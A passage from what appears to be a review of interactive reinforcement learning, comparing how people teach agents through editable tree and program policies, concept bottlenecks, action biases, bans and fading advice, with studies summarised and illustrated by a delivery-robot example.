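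In the kitchen with the barrier, the network group had significantly higher best scores than every other group, including the editing group (p < 0.001). No group improved significantly from the first round to the last. The editing group's scores fell after the first round and later recovered, perhaps because people needed time to learn what their edits did. Several people in the editing group beat the network group's best score in the third or fourth round.

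Editing was more useful in the second kitchen. The editing and automatic groups both improved significantly over the four rounds (p < 0.01 for each). In the last round, the editing group scored significantly higher than the visible-tree group. The network group scored significantly higher than the automatic, visible-tree and hidden-tree groups, but not the editing group. With only ten people per group, the lack of a significant difference does not show that editing a tree was as good as having the network.

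The network also started out stronger, having scored 403 in the first kitchen and 295 in the second with simulated partners, compared with 315 and 171 for the trees. The fairest test of editing is therefore the comparison with the visible-tree group, which started with the same tree and looked at it between rounds but could not change it. The editing group did better than this group in the second kitchen. Seeing the tree without editing it brought no measurable benefit over not seeing it.

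A team's score depends on both the person's play and the agent's quality, and the researchers did not test the edited trees with a standard partner. Part of the editing group's improvement may therefore have come from people understanding their own edits and adapting to them. Practice alone probably does not explain the improvement, since people with an unchanged tree practised just as much and did not improve significantly.

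Ratings of the editor's usability averaged 58 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28. People who were familiar with decision trees improved more in the second kitchen, and most participants were engineering students. Two simple hand-written policies that share ingredients scored 408 points in that kitchen, and no group came close to that score.

### Instructions for the structure, demonstrations for the numbers

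Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, replace the tree editor with ordinary language. Their system learns by imitation, not from reward, and works in a cycle:

1. The teacher types an instruction, such as "slow down before turns", or demonstrates the task.
2. After a new instruction, a language model reads all the instructions so far, describes a suitable policy in English and writes it as a program. The program determines which quantities affect which actions.
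3. The system adjusts the numbers in the program until its actions match the demonstrations as closely as possible.
4. The teacher reads the English description as a summary of the policy, and can watch the policy from any starting position.
5. The teacher adds or removes instructions and demonstrations until satisfied.

A small example from the paper keeps a car at a steady speed:

speed gap = desired speed − current speed

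gas = 0.01 × speed gap, if the gap is positive

The program brakes if the gap is negative. With a desired speed of 60 and a current speed of 40, the gap is 20, so the program sets the gas to 0.2 and the brake to 0. The rule that the gap controls the pedals comes from the instructions, and the numbers come from the demonstrations. A teacher who always drives at about 50 will get a desired speed of about 50, even after typing "go fast". Zhu and colleagues point out that the system treats whatever speed the teacher demonstrates as fast and cannot follow an instruction to go faster.

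The structure is sparse: each quantity affects only a few others. This should stop the policy from picking up accidental habits in the demonstrations. If a novice tends to brake whenever the car points slightly left, a general network may copy the habit, but the program above cannot, because it has no connection between direction and braking.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system with 34 people, most of whom had little or no experience of developing AI. Each taught a simulated car to drive round a track. Half used InterPReT, and the other half trained a general neural network using only demonstrations. Both groups could watch their car as often as they liked and decided for themselves when to stop teaching.

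The two groups' cars were about equally fast from a normal start on the training track (51.5 and 49.6). The InterPReT group needed fewer recorded examples of driving to reach that speed (5,455 on average, against 9,699, p = 0.020). Their cars also scored higher than the other group's when conditions changed, by 8.1 points on new tracks, 8.5 from difficult starting positions and 11.0 when the researchers disturbed the controls. All three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests.

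This is good evidence that the whole system improves the teaching outcome, but not that the summary does, because the comparison group lacked the instructions and the structured program as well as the summary. Zhu and colleagues later used the InterPReT group's data to train a program that the language model had written without the instructions, and a general network with features based on the instructions. Both did worse than InterPReT's policies, which suggests that the instructions and the structure each matter. However, people had chosen their demonstrations while watching InterPReT's policies, so the data may have suited InterPReT best. Neither comparison removed the summary, so they don't show whether it helps.

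The best evidence that the summary was useful is a single exchange. One participant read in the summary that the car slowed down for sharp corners, which were marked as "border=1". The participant then asked for the car to accelerate where "border<0.4", and the next program contained that threshold. Someone who can't program can therefore learn the program's terms from the summary and then change a particular line.

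The summary can also differ from the final program, because the language model writes it before the system fits the numbers. The same summary gave the desired speed as 25 near sharp corners and 85 elsewhere. If the program treats these numbers as adjustable, fitting them to the demonstrations may change them without updating the text. A new instruction also makes the language model rewrite the program, so a request about corners could affect how the car drives on a straight road.

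The two groups gave their systems almost identical usability ratings. Zhu and colleagues report p = 0.0235 for the claim that InterPReT was no less usable, but the test statistic they give, 0.059, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.5. The ratings are not evidence that InterPReT was harder to use, but they do not rule it out.

### Describing a policy and letting it learn

An agent that learns from reward as well as from a teacher can outperform the teacher. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) translate a person's description of a policy into a decision tree and improve the tree by reinforcement learning. The system then explains the resulting policy as a tree or in sentences.

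To train the translator, the researchers asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to build a tree from a fixed list of conditions and actions and then describe it in their own words. They collected 200 trees and descriptions for a taxi that chooses where to look for passengers, and 200 for a car on a busy highway. The translator reproduced the whole tree correctly for 87 percent of taxi descriptions and 81 percent of highway descriptions. In the other cases, a teacher would start with a tree that differed from their description. People who had not just built a tree might describe their policy less systematically, so the translator would probably make more mistakes.

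The translated tree becomes a soft tree, which PPO then improves. In both tasks, a tree that started from a description earned more reward at the beginning than a tree with random starting values, and reached a higher maximum. But the researchers tried 15 to 25 descriptions and plotted only the best, so the results show that a good description can help but leave open whether a typical one does.

To explain the final policy, the system turns the soft tree back into an ordinary one by keeping only the feature with the largest weight in each question. Suppose the question at a node is whether 0.6 × a + 0.5 × b is greater than 0. The simplified question is whether a is greater than 0. If a is 0.4 and b is −0.6, the sum is −0.06, so the trained policy leans towards "no", but the tree shown to the teacher takes the "yes" branch. Paleja and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using yes-or-no questions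 whenever the agent acts, including during training.

Tambwekar and colleagues also showed 231 people the highway car's policy as a tree, a program, a plain description or a description with simpler wording and indentation. People who saw the tree predicted the car's next actions best, averaging over one more correct answer out of four than people who read either description. Yet people rated the simplified description as more useful than the tree, and those with little computer science experience also made better predictions with it. The best format for a teacher may therefore depend on their background. But these people had not specified the policy and could not change it, so the study does not show whether any format helps a teacher improve an agent.

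### When training overwrites an edit

In the cooking study, the trees that people edited did not continue learning, so nothing overwrote the edits. The trees in the automatic group did learn, but people in that group could not edit them. In interactive training, a teacher would edit a policy that is still learning, and the learning algorithm may then undo those edits.

Suppose the delivery robot's policy is a tree, and the teacher edits the leaf for the junction so that the robot takes the long corridor 90 percent of the time and the short one 10 percent. The Q-values are still 4.6 for the long corridor and 5.0 for the short one, so the value of the junction is 0.9 × 4.6 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 4.64. The long corridor therefore has an advantage of −0.04 and the short one 0.36. An algorithm such as PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, so it will gradually shift the robot back to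 the short corridor, which is still the better choice under the reward because the edit did not change it.

Letting training change the teacher's tree is useful when the teacher is wrong. Tambwekar and colleagues added reinforcement learning because people often describe policies that are good but not the best possible. But the final tree looks the same whether training has corrected a mistake or erased a preference. They show one person's original tree next to the optimised version, but do not report how much of people's descriptions usually survives.

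A system could protect an edit by excluding that part of the tree from training, but this would also protect any mistake there. *Programmatic* policies, which are written as programs, offer looser protection. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that some methods use a sketch to restrict the form of the programs the learner can search. The robot's teacher could use a sketch to require the program to check whether patients are asleep before it chooses a corridor. But if the sketch doesn't also specify which corridor to take when they are asleep, training may still produce a program that takes the short one.

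### Changing what the agent can take into account

An edit can also last if the teacher makes it before learning starts. In a concept-based policy, the agent first translates its input into named concepts, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle, and chooses actions using only those concepts. The teacher can remove a concept and train the agent again. Retraining cannot bring back a habit that depended on that concept, because the agent no longer receives that information.

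In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) edited the concepts available to an agent to correct how it played the video game Pong. A decision tree distilled from the original agent showed that it moved its paddle according to the position of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This had worked well because the opponent follows the ball so closely that their positions are more than 99 percent correlated. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent played no better than chance. They then removed the opponent from those concepts and trained a new agent, which could play both versions of the game.

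Ordinary network agents failed in the same way, although heatmaps had marked the ball, the opponent and the agent's own paddle as relevant. The heatmaps, a common kind of explanation, did not show how the network used these objects. In this case, the researchers could see from the readable policy what the heatmaps had missed and which concept they had to remove.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* describes a faster repair of the same fault. The researchers distilled a Pong network into a short program, found the opponent's vertical position in one of its six conditions, and replaced it with the ball's. The edited program played the normal game as well as before and did not play worse when the opponent stood still after each return. The repair took no retraining, but it left the original network unchanged, so the fault could reappear if that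 network kept learning and the researchers distilled it again.

People can also correct a concept's value while the agent is acting, for example by changing a corridor's status from "clear" to "blocked". This changes the agent's estimate of the current state, but not its rule for choosing actions. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such corrections improve a policy's performance more if its concepts are relevant to its decisions.

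All these methods need suitable named features for what matters in the task. Delfosse and colleagues took the positions of objects directly from the game's memory. They note that objects alone are not enough in Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent must also navigate a maze. If nobody has given the delivery robot a feature for sleeping patients, the teacher cannot add a question about them to the robot's tree. The teacher could still judge or demonstrate the right behaviour, because neither requires a named feature.

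### One edit, many states

Readable policies are short because each rule applies to many states, so an edit that improves the agent's behavior in one state can worsen it in others. The cooking agent's 13 yes-or-no features allow 8,192 combinations, although many may never occur. A tree with two leaves tests only one feature, so each leaf covers 4,096 combinations. A person who changes a leaf because the agent once fetched an onion at the wrong moment changes what the agent does in all 4,096.

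More questions make an edit more precise, but also make the tree longer. A limit of four questions per path rules out some exceptions. For example, the teacher would need five questions to make the robot use the long corridor only at this junction, in the morning, with a full battery, without an urgent parcel and when nothing blocks the way. Tambwekar and colleagues set the same limit and found it sufficient for most behaviour in their two tasks, but acknowledge that other tasks may need deeper trees.

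In the video game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no reward for picking up a diver, so the agent did not bring them to the surface. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* added one line at the start of the agent's program, telling it to go up if a diver's horizontal position was above zero. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5 percent of cases, up from 18.6 percent. The risk is that the new line comes first and so overrides every other rule, including any that would steer the submarine away from an enemy above it. The paper's text does not give the edit's effect on the game score.

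How often a policy uses a rule is a poor guide to how much its performance depends on that rule. In *Prism* (2026), an agent plays the board game Go using about 64 learned concepts. When the researchers replaced the agent's moves with random legal ones wherever one particular concept was active (15.4 percent of positions), its win rate against another program fell from 100 to 51.8 percent. Doing the same for any of 60 other concepts lowered the win rate by less than five percentage points. With figures like these, a teacher would know which parts of a policy to edit most carefully.

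The safest check is to run the edited policy before accepting it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* does this for automatic simplifications and keeps a change only if the new policy performs about as well as the old one. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model edits a humanoid robot's program and stops after three attempts to improve each version, because small changes cannot always repair the program's logic.

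Such a check would catch accidental damage from a teacher's edits, but it might also reject deliberate choices, such as sending the robot down the long corridor. The system should therefore report the loss of expected reward and the states where behaviour has changed, and let the teacher decide whether to keep the edit.

### What readability costs

The trees in the cooking study scored 22 and 42 percent lower with simulated partners than the networks did. Other readable policies have come much closer to matching networks. The concept-based agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained did at least as well as ordinary networks on all nine games tested, and slightly better on five. But the researchers had removed concepts they considered unimportant and added rewards in some games, so the agents' scores include the benefit of that guidance. The programs in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic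 Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* matched or beat their networks on six of eight Atari games, but could not control two simulated walking and hopping robots.

Recent work uses language models to write the program, which removes the restriction to trees. The results still vary with the task and the measure:

- Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, report performance comparable to PPO on two standard control tasks.
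- *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) describes a 59-line program for landing a simulated spacecraft. It earned 67 percent of PPO's average reward (143.6 against 214) but landed successfully more often (70 percent against 60).
- In *Code to Control* (2026), programs beat PPO on all six Atari games when PPO had 100,000 steps of practice. With 20 million steps, PPO caught up on three of them.

The Atari result suggests that programs have their greatest advantage early in training, when a teacher is most likely to step in. But the language model's training data may have covered these famous games, and it would include less about a particular hospital's corridors.

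*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) compares many kinds of readable policy and finds that no single kind offers the best balance of readability and performance across tasks. Making a policy more readable does not always lower its performance and sometimes improves it. The study had no human participants, so it estimates readability using proxies for how easily a person could work through a policy's decisions.

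A policy may also be readable in principle but hard to edit. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents a factory scheduling rule that adds up five weighted features and, if the total is positive, gives priority to the job with the most work left. The signs of the weights show which way each feature pushes the decision. But a manager who wanted to apply this priority slightly less often would have to guess which weight to change and by how much, and the change would affect every decision that uses the rule.

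Few researchers have tested whether people can edit a policy's structure. *Scheduling That Speaks* and *DiPRL* (2026), which also learns policies as programs, both leave studies with people to future work. The dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) calls such studies the most pressing need for concept-based agents. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated several kinds of policy for Pong and gave the editable programs the highest scores, but the researchers made the edits themselves.

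## How biases and action restrictions change what is learned

A teacher can bias or restrict the choices of almost any agent, whereas editing a policy requires that it be readable. In Sophie's Kitchen, for example, a teacher could restrict the agent's next action by clicking an object. What the agent learns depends on how the system applies this guidance, so two agents that act the same way under guidance may behave differently once it ends.

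### Adding the teacher's preference to the choice

In action biasing, the agent adds the teacher's preference to its own Q-values whenever it chooses an action:

chosen action = the action with the highest Q(s, a) + B·H(s, a)

Here H(s, a) is the teacher's preference for action a in state s, and B is the weight of that preference. Suppose H is 1 for the long corridor at the delivery robot's junction and 0 for the other two actions. With B at 1, the long corridor's total is 5.6 and the short corridor's is 5.0. The robot takes the long corridor while B exceeds 0.4 and returns to the short one when B falls below that. The Q-values stay at 4.6 for the long corridor and 5.0 for the short one.

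*Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) compares action biasing with three other methods. In control sharing, the agent chooses at random at each step whether to follow its own policy or the teacher's. If it chooses the teacher's policy 30 percent of the time, the robot follows the advice at the junction on about 30 percent of its trips, however low its Q-value for the long corridor. By contrast, action biasing with a bias of 1 would have no effect if the robot's Q-value for the long corridor were 1.5. The other two methods are reward shaping, which adds B·H to the reward, and Q augmentation, which adds it to the Q-values.

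The strength of a bias also depends on the numbers the system assigns to advice. In their simulated Pac-Man games, Yu and colleagues set H to +10 for the advised action and −10 for all others, and lowered B from 1 by 1/30,000 after each game. With these settings and unchanged Q-values, the robot at the junction would follow the advice to take the long corridor for 29,400 trips, until B fell to 0.02, and then abruptly change corridors. With H values of 1 and 0, it would switch after 18,000 trips.

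Ten volunteers and several simulated teachers tried the four methods. On a small Pac-Man grid, the volunteers' guidance generally helped more through action biasing and control sharing than through changes to the reward or the Q-values. On a simulated cart-and-pole balancing task, all four methods were only slightly better than no guidance. Performance with action biasing and control sharing also dropped more when the advice was often wrong. In the worst case, simulated teachers gave advice at every step of the cart task but were right only half the time, which is chance level with two actions. The agent with control sharing never settled on a policy, and the other three did far worse than an agent without guidance.

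Yu and colleagues also built an algorithm that switches between the four methods from game to game, favouring those that have earned more reward. It performed best when the volunteers taught Pac-Man. But the same advice may affect the choice of action in one game and the reward in the next, which makes its effect harder for a teacher to follow.

Even action biasing can change the Q-values of earlier states, depending on the learning rule. Consider two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa. Q-learning updates the estimate for driving to the junction using the best Q-value there, 5.0. Sarsa uses the Q-value of the action the agent takes next, which is 4.6 while the bias lasts. Two robots could therefore make identical trips, but only the one using Sarsa would lower its estimate for driving to the junction.

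### What a blocked action teaches the agent

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to restrict an agent's actions, called action pruning. A program between the agent and its environment enforces the restrictions, so the method works with any learning algorithm. If the agent picks a forbidden action, the program blocks it, leaves the agent in the same state and gives it a low reward. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid tries to step into a lava pit that carries a reward of −200. The agent stays where it is and receives −200 or less, with no sign that a person intervened.

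The agent's data therefore don't distinguish a ban from a fact about the building. If the program punished each attempt to enter the short corridor with −200, the robot's Q-value for that action would settle at about −195, which is the penalty plus 4.6 for still being at the junction. With the penalty of −0.01 that Abel and colleagues used in another task, it would settle at 4.59. Neither value depends on the corridor itself. A system can instead remove the action from the list of options, which leaves the action's Q-value unchanged.

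Abel and colleagues also give a condition under which pruning keeps the best policy available. Suppose the teacher can estimate the best policy's Q-values to within β, and the system prunes an action only if the teacher's estimate for it is more than 2β below their highest estimate in that state. The best action is then never pruned, because even if the teacher rates it β too low and another action β too high, it appears at most 2β worse. By the same reasoning, any action that remains is at most 4β worse than the best.

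For example, suppose β is 0.5 and the teacher estimates 4.7 for the short corridor, 4.9 for the long one and 1.4 for the stairs. The rule prunes actions that are more than 1.0 below 4.9, so it removes the stairs and keeps both corridors. The rule does not permit banning the short corridor. If the teacher bans it anyway because patients are sleeping there, a reason the reward leaves out, the guarantee does not cover that ban.

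Abel and colleagues state the limit of 4β for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only a single bad choice followed by perfect behaviour. A robot that passes ten junctions could lose up to 4β at each of them.

In their experiments, a program rather than a person blocked the agent's actions. In a simplified version of Pong with a speed limit, an agent that could not exceed the limit did much better early on than an unrestricted one. The unrestricted agent had nearly caught up after 400,000 actions, but its total reward over the whole period was around five times worse. In a taxi task, preventing the agent from dropping its passenger in the wrong place sped up learning. These restrictions were sensible and served the same purpose as the reward, so the results don't show what happens when a teacher forbids something that the reward favours.

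A teacher may also impose a restriction without knowing it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that when a teacher labels an action "bad", some methods remove it from the agent's options in that state, so a mild criticism becomes a ban. Other methods extend a teacher's bans automatically. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes a system in which a person blocks catastrophic actions until a classifier has learned to block them. The classifier may then block actions the person would have allowed.

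### One turn with five possible causes

Suppose the robot now takes the long corridor on every trip, except when it explores. The cause may be a bias, a ban or its learned values, and the robot's behaviour after the guidance ends depends on the cause.

To compare the cases, we assume that the robot chooses at random among its three options on one trip in ten. It then tries the short corridor about once every 30 trips when it prefers another option. We also assume that each try moves the short corridor's Q-value 30 percent of the way towards its true value of 5.0, while the long corridor's value stays at 4.6.

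| Why the robot takes the long corridor | Q-value of the short corridor | After the guidance ends |
|---|---|---|
| Bias with B = 1, added after the robot had learned both values | 5.0 | Takes the short corridor again |
| Ban that deletes the option, imposed after the robot had learned both values | 5.0 | Takes the short corridor again |
| Ban that deletes the option, in force from the start | 0, its starting value | Needs 8 tries, or about 240 trips, to prefer the short corridor |
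| Ban with a penalty of −200 | About −195 | Needs 18 tries, or about 540 trips, to prefer the short corridor |
| Learned values, after a slow new door made the short corridor worse | 4.2 | Keeps to the long corridor, as there was no guidance to end |

The ban from the start is the easiest case to misread. When the teacher lifts it and the robot continues down the long corridor, the teacher may conclude that the robot has learned to prefer that route, even though it has never tried the short one. If the robot has stopped exploring, it will never try it. The starting value also matters, because a robot that rated every untried action at 10 would enter the short corridor on its first trip after the ban.

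A teacher who banned a route to keep the robot away from sleeping patients may be glad if the robot still avoids it after the ban is lifted. But this habit lasts only because the robot lacks experience of the route, and a few exploratory trips that happen to go well could end it. A teacher who banned the short corridor during building work will want the robot to use it again and may have to prompt it, for example with a temporary bias toward the corridor.

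### Advice that fades out

A method known as policy-invariant explicit shaping deliberately removes the teacher's influence over time. The agent keeps two sets of estimates. It learns its Q-values from the original reward alone, and separately learns an estimate A of how much approval it will receive from the teacher in the future. It then chooses

the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ξ·A(s, a)

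The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each attempt at the task until it reaches zero. If A is 1 for the long corridor and 0 for the other options, and C is 50, the robot follows the advice for about 30 trips. It then returns to the short corridor, even though nothing in the building has changed. A teacher who can't see ξ might think the robot has forgotten the advice and give the same advice again.

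Unlike H in action biasing, A accounts for future approval, so approval for entering the long corridor also makes the robot more likely to drive to the junction. While ξ is high, the robot might go round in circles to collect more approval, as it might with badly designed reward shaping. But A does not change the reward from which the robot learns its Q-values, and the incentive disappears when ξ reaches zero.

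The method's developers tested it with programmed advice. On a tiny grid, advice that led away from the goal delayed the agent, but the agent found the best route soon after the bias faded. Good advice sped up learning on three larger tasks. The developers recommend a large C for good advice and a small C for bad advice, so somebody has to judge the advice beforehand. The agent is guaranteed to end up with the best policy only if it keeps trying every action, so permanently banning an action would remove that guarantee.

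One form of reward shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged. In potential-based shaping, which Abel and colleagues describe, the designer assigns each state a number called its potential, and the agent receives a bonus for moving to a state with a higher one:

F = γ × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

If the discount factor γ is 1 (so later rewards count in full) and the potential is 1 in the long corridor and 0 everywhere else, the robot gains 1 when it enters the long corridor and loses 1 when it leaves. These cancel, so it can't profit from going in circles, and the short corridor is still better by 0.4 overall.

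Both methods suit advice meant to save the agent time, such as a tip that the stairs are a dead end. They don't work for a lasting wish that the reward omits, such as letting patients sleep, because they are designed so that such a wish has no effect in the end. A system that fades advice should therefore ask the teacher whether the advice is meant to save time or to last. If it is meant to last, the teacher has to change the reward or keep the bias or ban in force.

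Advice may help most early in training. In Pac-Man, Yu and colleagues found that early guidance was far more efficient than guidance given late or at regular intervals. However, they lowered B throughout training, so late advice also carried less weight, and the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to timing.

### Advice weighted by certainty

A system can also give advice less weight when the teacher is unsure of it. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024), a teacher rates places from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good) before training. The system combines each rating with an uncertainty between 0 and 1 and adjusts the probabilities of the actions that lead to that place.

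The system represents each rating by three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the place is good, disbelief and uncertainty. With u at 0.5, a rating of +2 gives a belief of 0.5 and a disbelief of 0, and a rating of −2 gives the reverse. If the agent currently takes an action with probability p, the rule for combining the two opinions simplifies to the following for the two extreme ratings:

new weight after +2 = p / (1 − (1 − u)(1 − p))

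new weight after −2 = p·u / (1 − p(1 − u))

The system then rescales the weights so that the probabilities of all actions in the state add up to 1. Suppose the delivery robot has not yet learned anything and takes each of its three options at the junction with a probability of one third. A single rating of the long corridor would change its probability of going there as follows:

| Uncertainty u | After a rating of +2 | After a rating of −2 |
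|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 37% | 30% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |

Completely certain advice in favour of the corridor only biases the robot, which still goes elsewhere 40 percent of the time, but equally certain advice against it reduces the probability of choosing it to zero. The negative advice therefore works as a ban, and an agent that chooses by these probabilities would gain no experience of the corridor. A teacher who gives a rating of −2 may not realise that it has this effect.

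Dagenais and David tested the method on a frozen lake, a grid of 144 cells in which about a fifth are holes. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so its total reward over 10,000 attempts is the number of successes. They repeated the tests in Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, which applies the method to software that changes design models step by step. The table gives the average number of successes over 30 runs when a person rated 10 or 5 percent of the cells:

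| Uncertainty u | 2024, 10% of cells | 2024, 5% of cells | 2025, 10% of cells | 2025, 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,908 | 7,576 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,608 | 4,657 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 4,727 | 1,718 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 2,738 | 1,360 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,908 | 629 | 1,126 | 1,109 |
| No advice | 607 | 607 | 698 | 698 |

Ratings for about 14 cells raised the success rate from 7 to 98 percent in the 2025 tests. The improvement was statistically significant up to an uncertainty of 0.4, but not at 0.6 or above. Some averages at 0.6 were several times the figure without advice, so individual runs must have varied widely.

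These results are weaker evidence for weighting advice by certainty than they look. The researchers set the uncertainty, u, themselves instead of asking the adviser how sure they were. The exception was the 2024 study's tests with two advisers, where they calculated u from the distance between the adviser and the cell. In the 2025 study, the adviser was one of the researchers and knew the whole map. The single adviser's ratings were therefore probably about as good at an uncertainty of 0.8 as at 0, which would explain why the agent did better when it gave them more weight. The main reason to weight advice by certainty is to reduce the harm from mistaken advice. Testing whether it does so would require teachers who are sometimes wrong and who report their own certainty.

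### What the teacher would need to see

The junction example suggests four displays, all of which draw on information that a system could record while the agent learns.

A system could show the agent's choice with and without guidance. With action biasing, it only has to compare the action with the highest Q + B·H to the one with the highest Q, and could report "long corridor with your advice, short corridor without it". It could also warn the teacher that the choice will change when B falls below 0.4. The comparison is harder if the guidance has become part of the reward or the policy, as in reward shaping or opinion-guided learning, because the system then has to keep a copy of the agent that learns without the guidance, or at least the policy from before the advice. Dagenais and David use the earlier policy in a diagram of the frozen lake, which marks actions in red if advice has made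 them less likely and in green if it has made them more likely. The diagram shows the policy before training begins, so it does not show how much of the advice remains afterward.

It would also help to know how often guidance changes the robot's action. Suppose the teacher's advice applies to 200 of the robot's last 1,000 decisions, but the robot would have done the same anyway in 170 of them. The advice changed 30 actions, or 3 percent. Yu and colleagues showed their volunteers the percentage of steps on which they had given input, which would be 20 percent here if the teacher had advised each of the 200 decisions separately. That figure measures how often the teacher gave advice, whether or not it changed the action. Even the 3 percent can understate the advice's influence, because one turn into another corridor may determine the robot's next 20 moves. Teachers who see any such percentage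 may also try to raise it for its own sake, as may have happened with the uncertainty bar in Tetris.

For a restriction, the teacher needs an estimate of its cost:

estimated cost = highest Q-value of any action − highest Q-value of a permitted action

Banning the short corridor lowers the robot's return by the same 0.4 each time it passes the junction. But if the ban has been in force from the start, the robot's Q-value for the short corridor is 0, so its highest Q-value is 4.6 and the display would show the teacher an estimated loss of zero. The estimate is wrong because the ban has kept the robot from learning the short corridor's value. A penalty of −200 leads to the same error.

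The system should therefore show the cost together with the amount of data behind it. For each action, it could report how often the agent has tried it, when the agent last did so and how many attempts a ban has blocked. For the short corridor, this might read "never tried, blocked 212 times, cost unknown". Dagenais and David do something similar in their pictures of finished policies, leaving cells blank if the agent never explored them. In the system that Abel and colleagues propose, only the program between the agent and its environment can keep this record, since the agent cannot distinguish a blocked action from a bad one. The record should also show whether the teacher or a classifier imposed the block. To fill a gap, the teacher could let the agent try the banned action in a simulator while keeping the ban in the building.

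None of these studies tested whether such displays help a teacher, and none explained a ban or an automatic safety filter to the person teaching the agent. Abel and colleagues had no human teachers, Yu and colleagues did not compare versions with and without their percentage display, and Dagenais and David used their pictures to analyse results. Researchers could use the five cases at the junction to test whether such displays help. They could show teachers the same robot in the same corridor, tell only half of them why it goes there, and see which teachers choose guidance that still has the intended effect after the ban or bias has ended.

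## Showing whether advice was used and whether an update helped

After giving guidance, a teacher wants to know whether the agent followed it and whether the agent improved as a result. The answers can differ, since the delivery robot may ignore a bad tip and still get faster, or follow a tip and get worse. Researchers have built displays for both questions and tested them with people, but only one of the two studies let people teach.

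### Two trees of preferences

Some learning algorithms adjust how much the teacher's advice counts. Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022), in *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*, start from a reward-shaping method of this kind:

shaped reward = original reward + z × advice reward

The agent learns the weight z, which can differ from state to state, while it tries to earn as much of the original reward as possible. It can therefore learn the task well even if the advice is bad. A teacher who sees it succeed may give the advice credit for this. Verma and colleagues call their remedy advice conformance verification, which means showing the teacher how much of the advice the agent uses and which parts it has rejected. Their method compares two trees:

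1. The system picks some states, pairs them up and shows the teacher a picture of each. The teacher chooses the better state in every pair.
2. The winners meet in new pairs until one state is left, as in a knockout tournament.
3. The system condenses the results into a tree in which each state appears once, above the states it beat. This is the teacher's preference tree.
4. The system converts the tree into the advice reward. States that aren't in the tree get a value based on how similar they are to those that are.
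5. At any point in training, the system repeats the tournament from the same starting pairs, but now the state with the higher shaped reward wins each match. The result is the agent's preference tree.

A tournament takes little of the teacher's time. With 16 states, the teacher answers 15 questions, whereas comparing every pair would take 120. But many pairs are never compared, and the starting pairs can favour a particular winner, so Verma and colleagues choose them mostly at random.

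To calculate the advice reward, the system gives each state at the bottom of the tree a fixed negative value. The value of any other state is the average, over the states directly below it, of

value of the lower state + constant × difference in rounds won

Suppose the robot's teacher sees four pictures. The long corridor beats the stairs, the short corridor beats a storeroom, and the long corridor beats the short one in the final. If the fixed value is −1 and the constant is 1, the storeroom and the stairs get −1, the short corridor gets −1 + 1 = 0, and the long corridor gets 1. (This leaves out a further adjustment for a state's depth in the tree.) With some made-up original rewards, the agent's tournament depends on z as follows:

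| State | Original reward | Advice reward | Shaped reward, z = 1 | Shaped reward, z = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long corridor | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Short corridor | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Storeroom | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Stairs | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.6 |

The agent chooses the long corridor when z is 1, and its tree matches the teacher's. When z is 0.1, it chooses the short corridor, and the teacher can see that the original reward has outweighed the advice.

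### An agent that succeeded without the advice

Verma and colleagues tried the method on a simulated humanoid that earns its original reward by walking. In one test, the advice was identical to the original reward. The weight z settled at about the same value in every state, and the two trees matched.

In the other test, a person preferred pictures of the humanoid standing upright, a posture that doesn't help it walk. The agent's tree ranked bent postures above upright ones, which showed that the agent had rejected the advice. A teacher who saw only the agent's performance might have thought the advice had worked, because the agent still earned close to the highest possible reward.

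A match between the trees is harder to interpret than a mismatch. When the advice repeats the original reward, the trees match even if z is zero, because the original reward alone puts the states in the same order, so the teacher can't tell whether the advice had no effect or was unnecessary. The trees also don't show how narrowly one option beat another. In the corridor example, the short corridor wins whether z is 0 or 0.39, but at 0.39 slightly more weight on the advice would change the winner. Printing the shaped rewards next to the pictures would show the margin.

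More importantly, the agent's tree comes from its shaped reward, not from its behaviour. The long corridor may be at the top of the tree while the robot still takes the short one, perhaps because it hasn't trained on the new reward for long enough, or because the short route leads to larger rewards later. The tree therefore shows whether the advice still affects the reward the agent learns from. To find out whether the agent follows the advice, the teacher would also need to know how often the agent's current policy reaches the preferred states.

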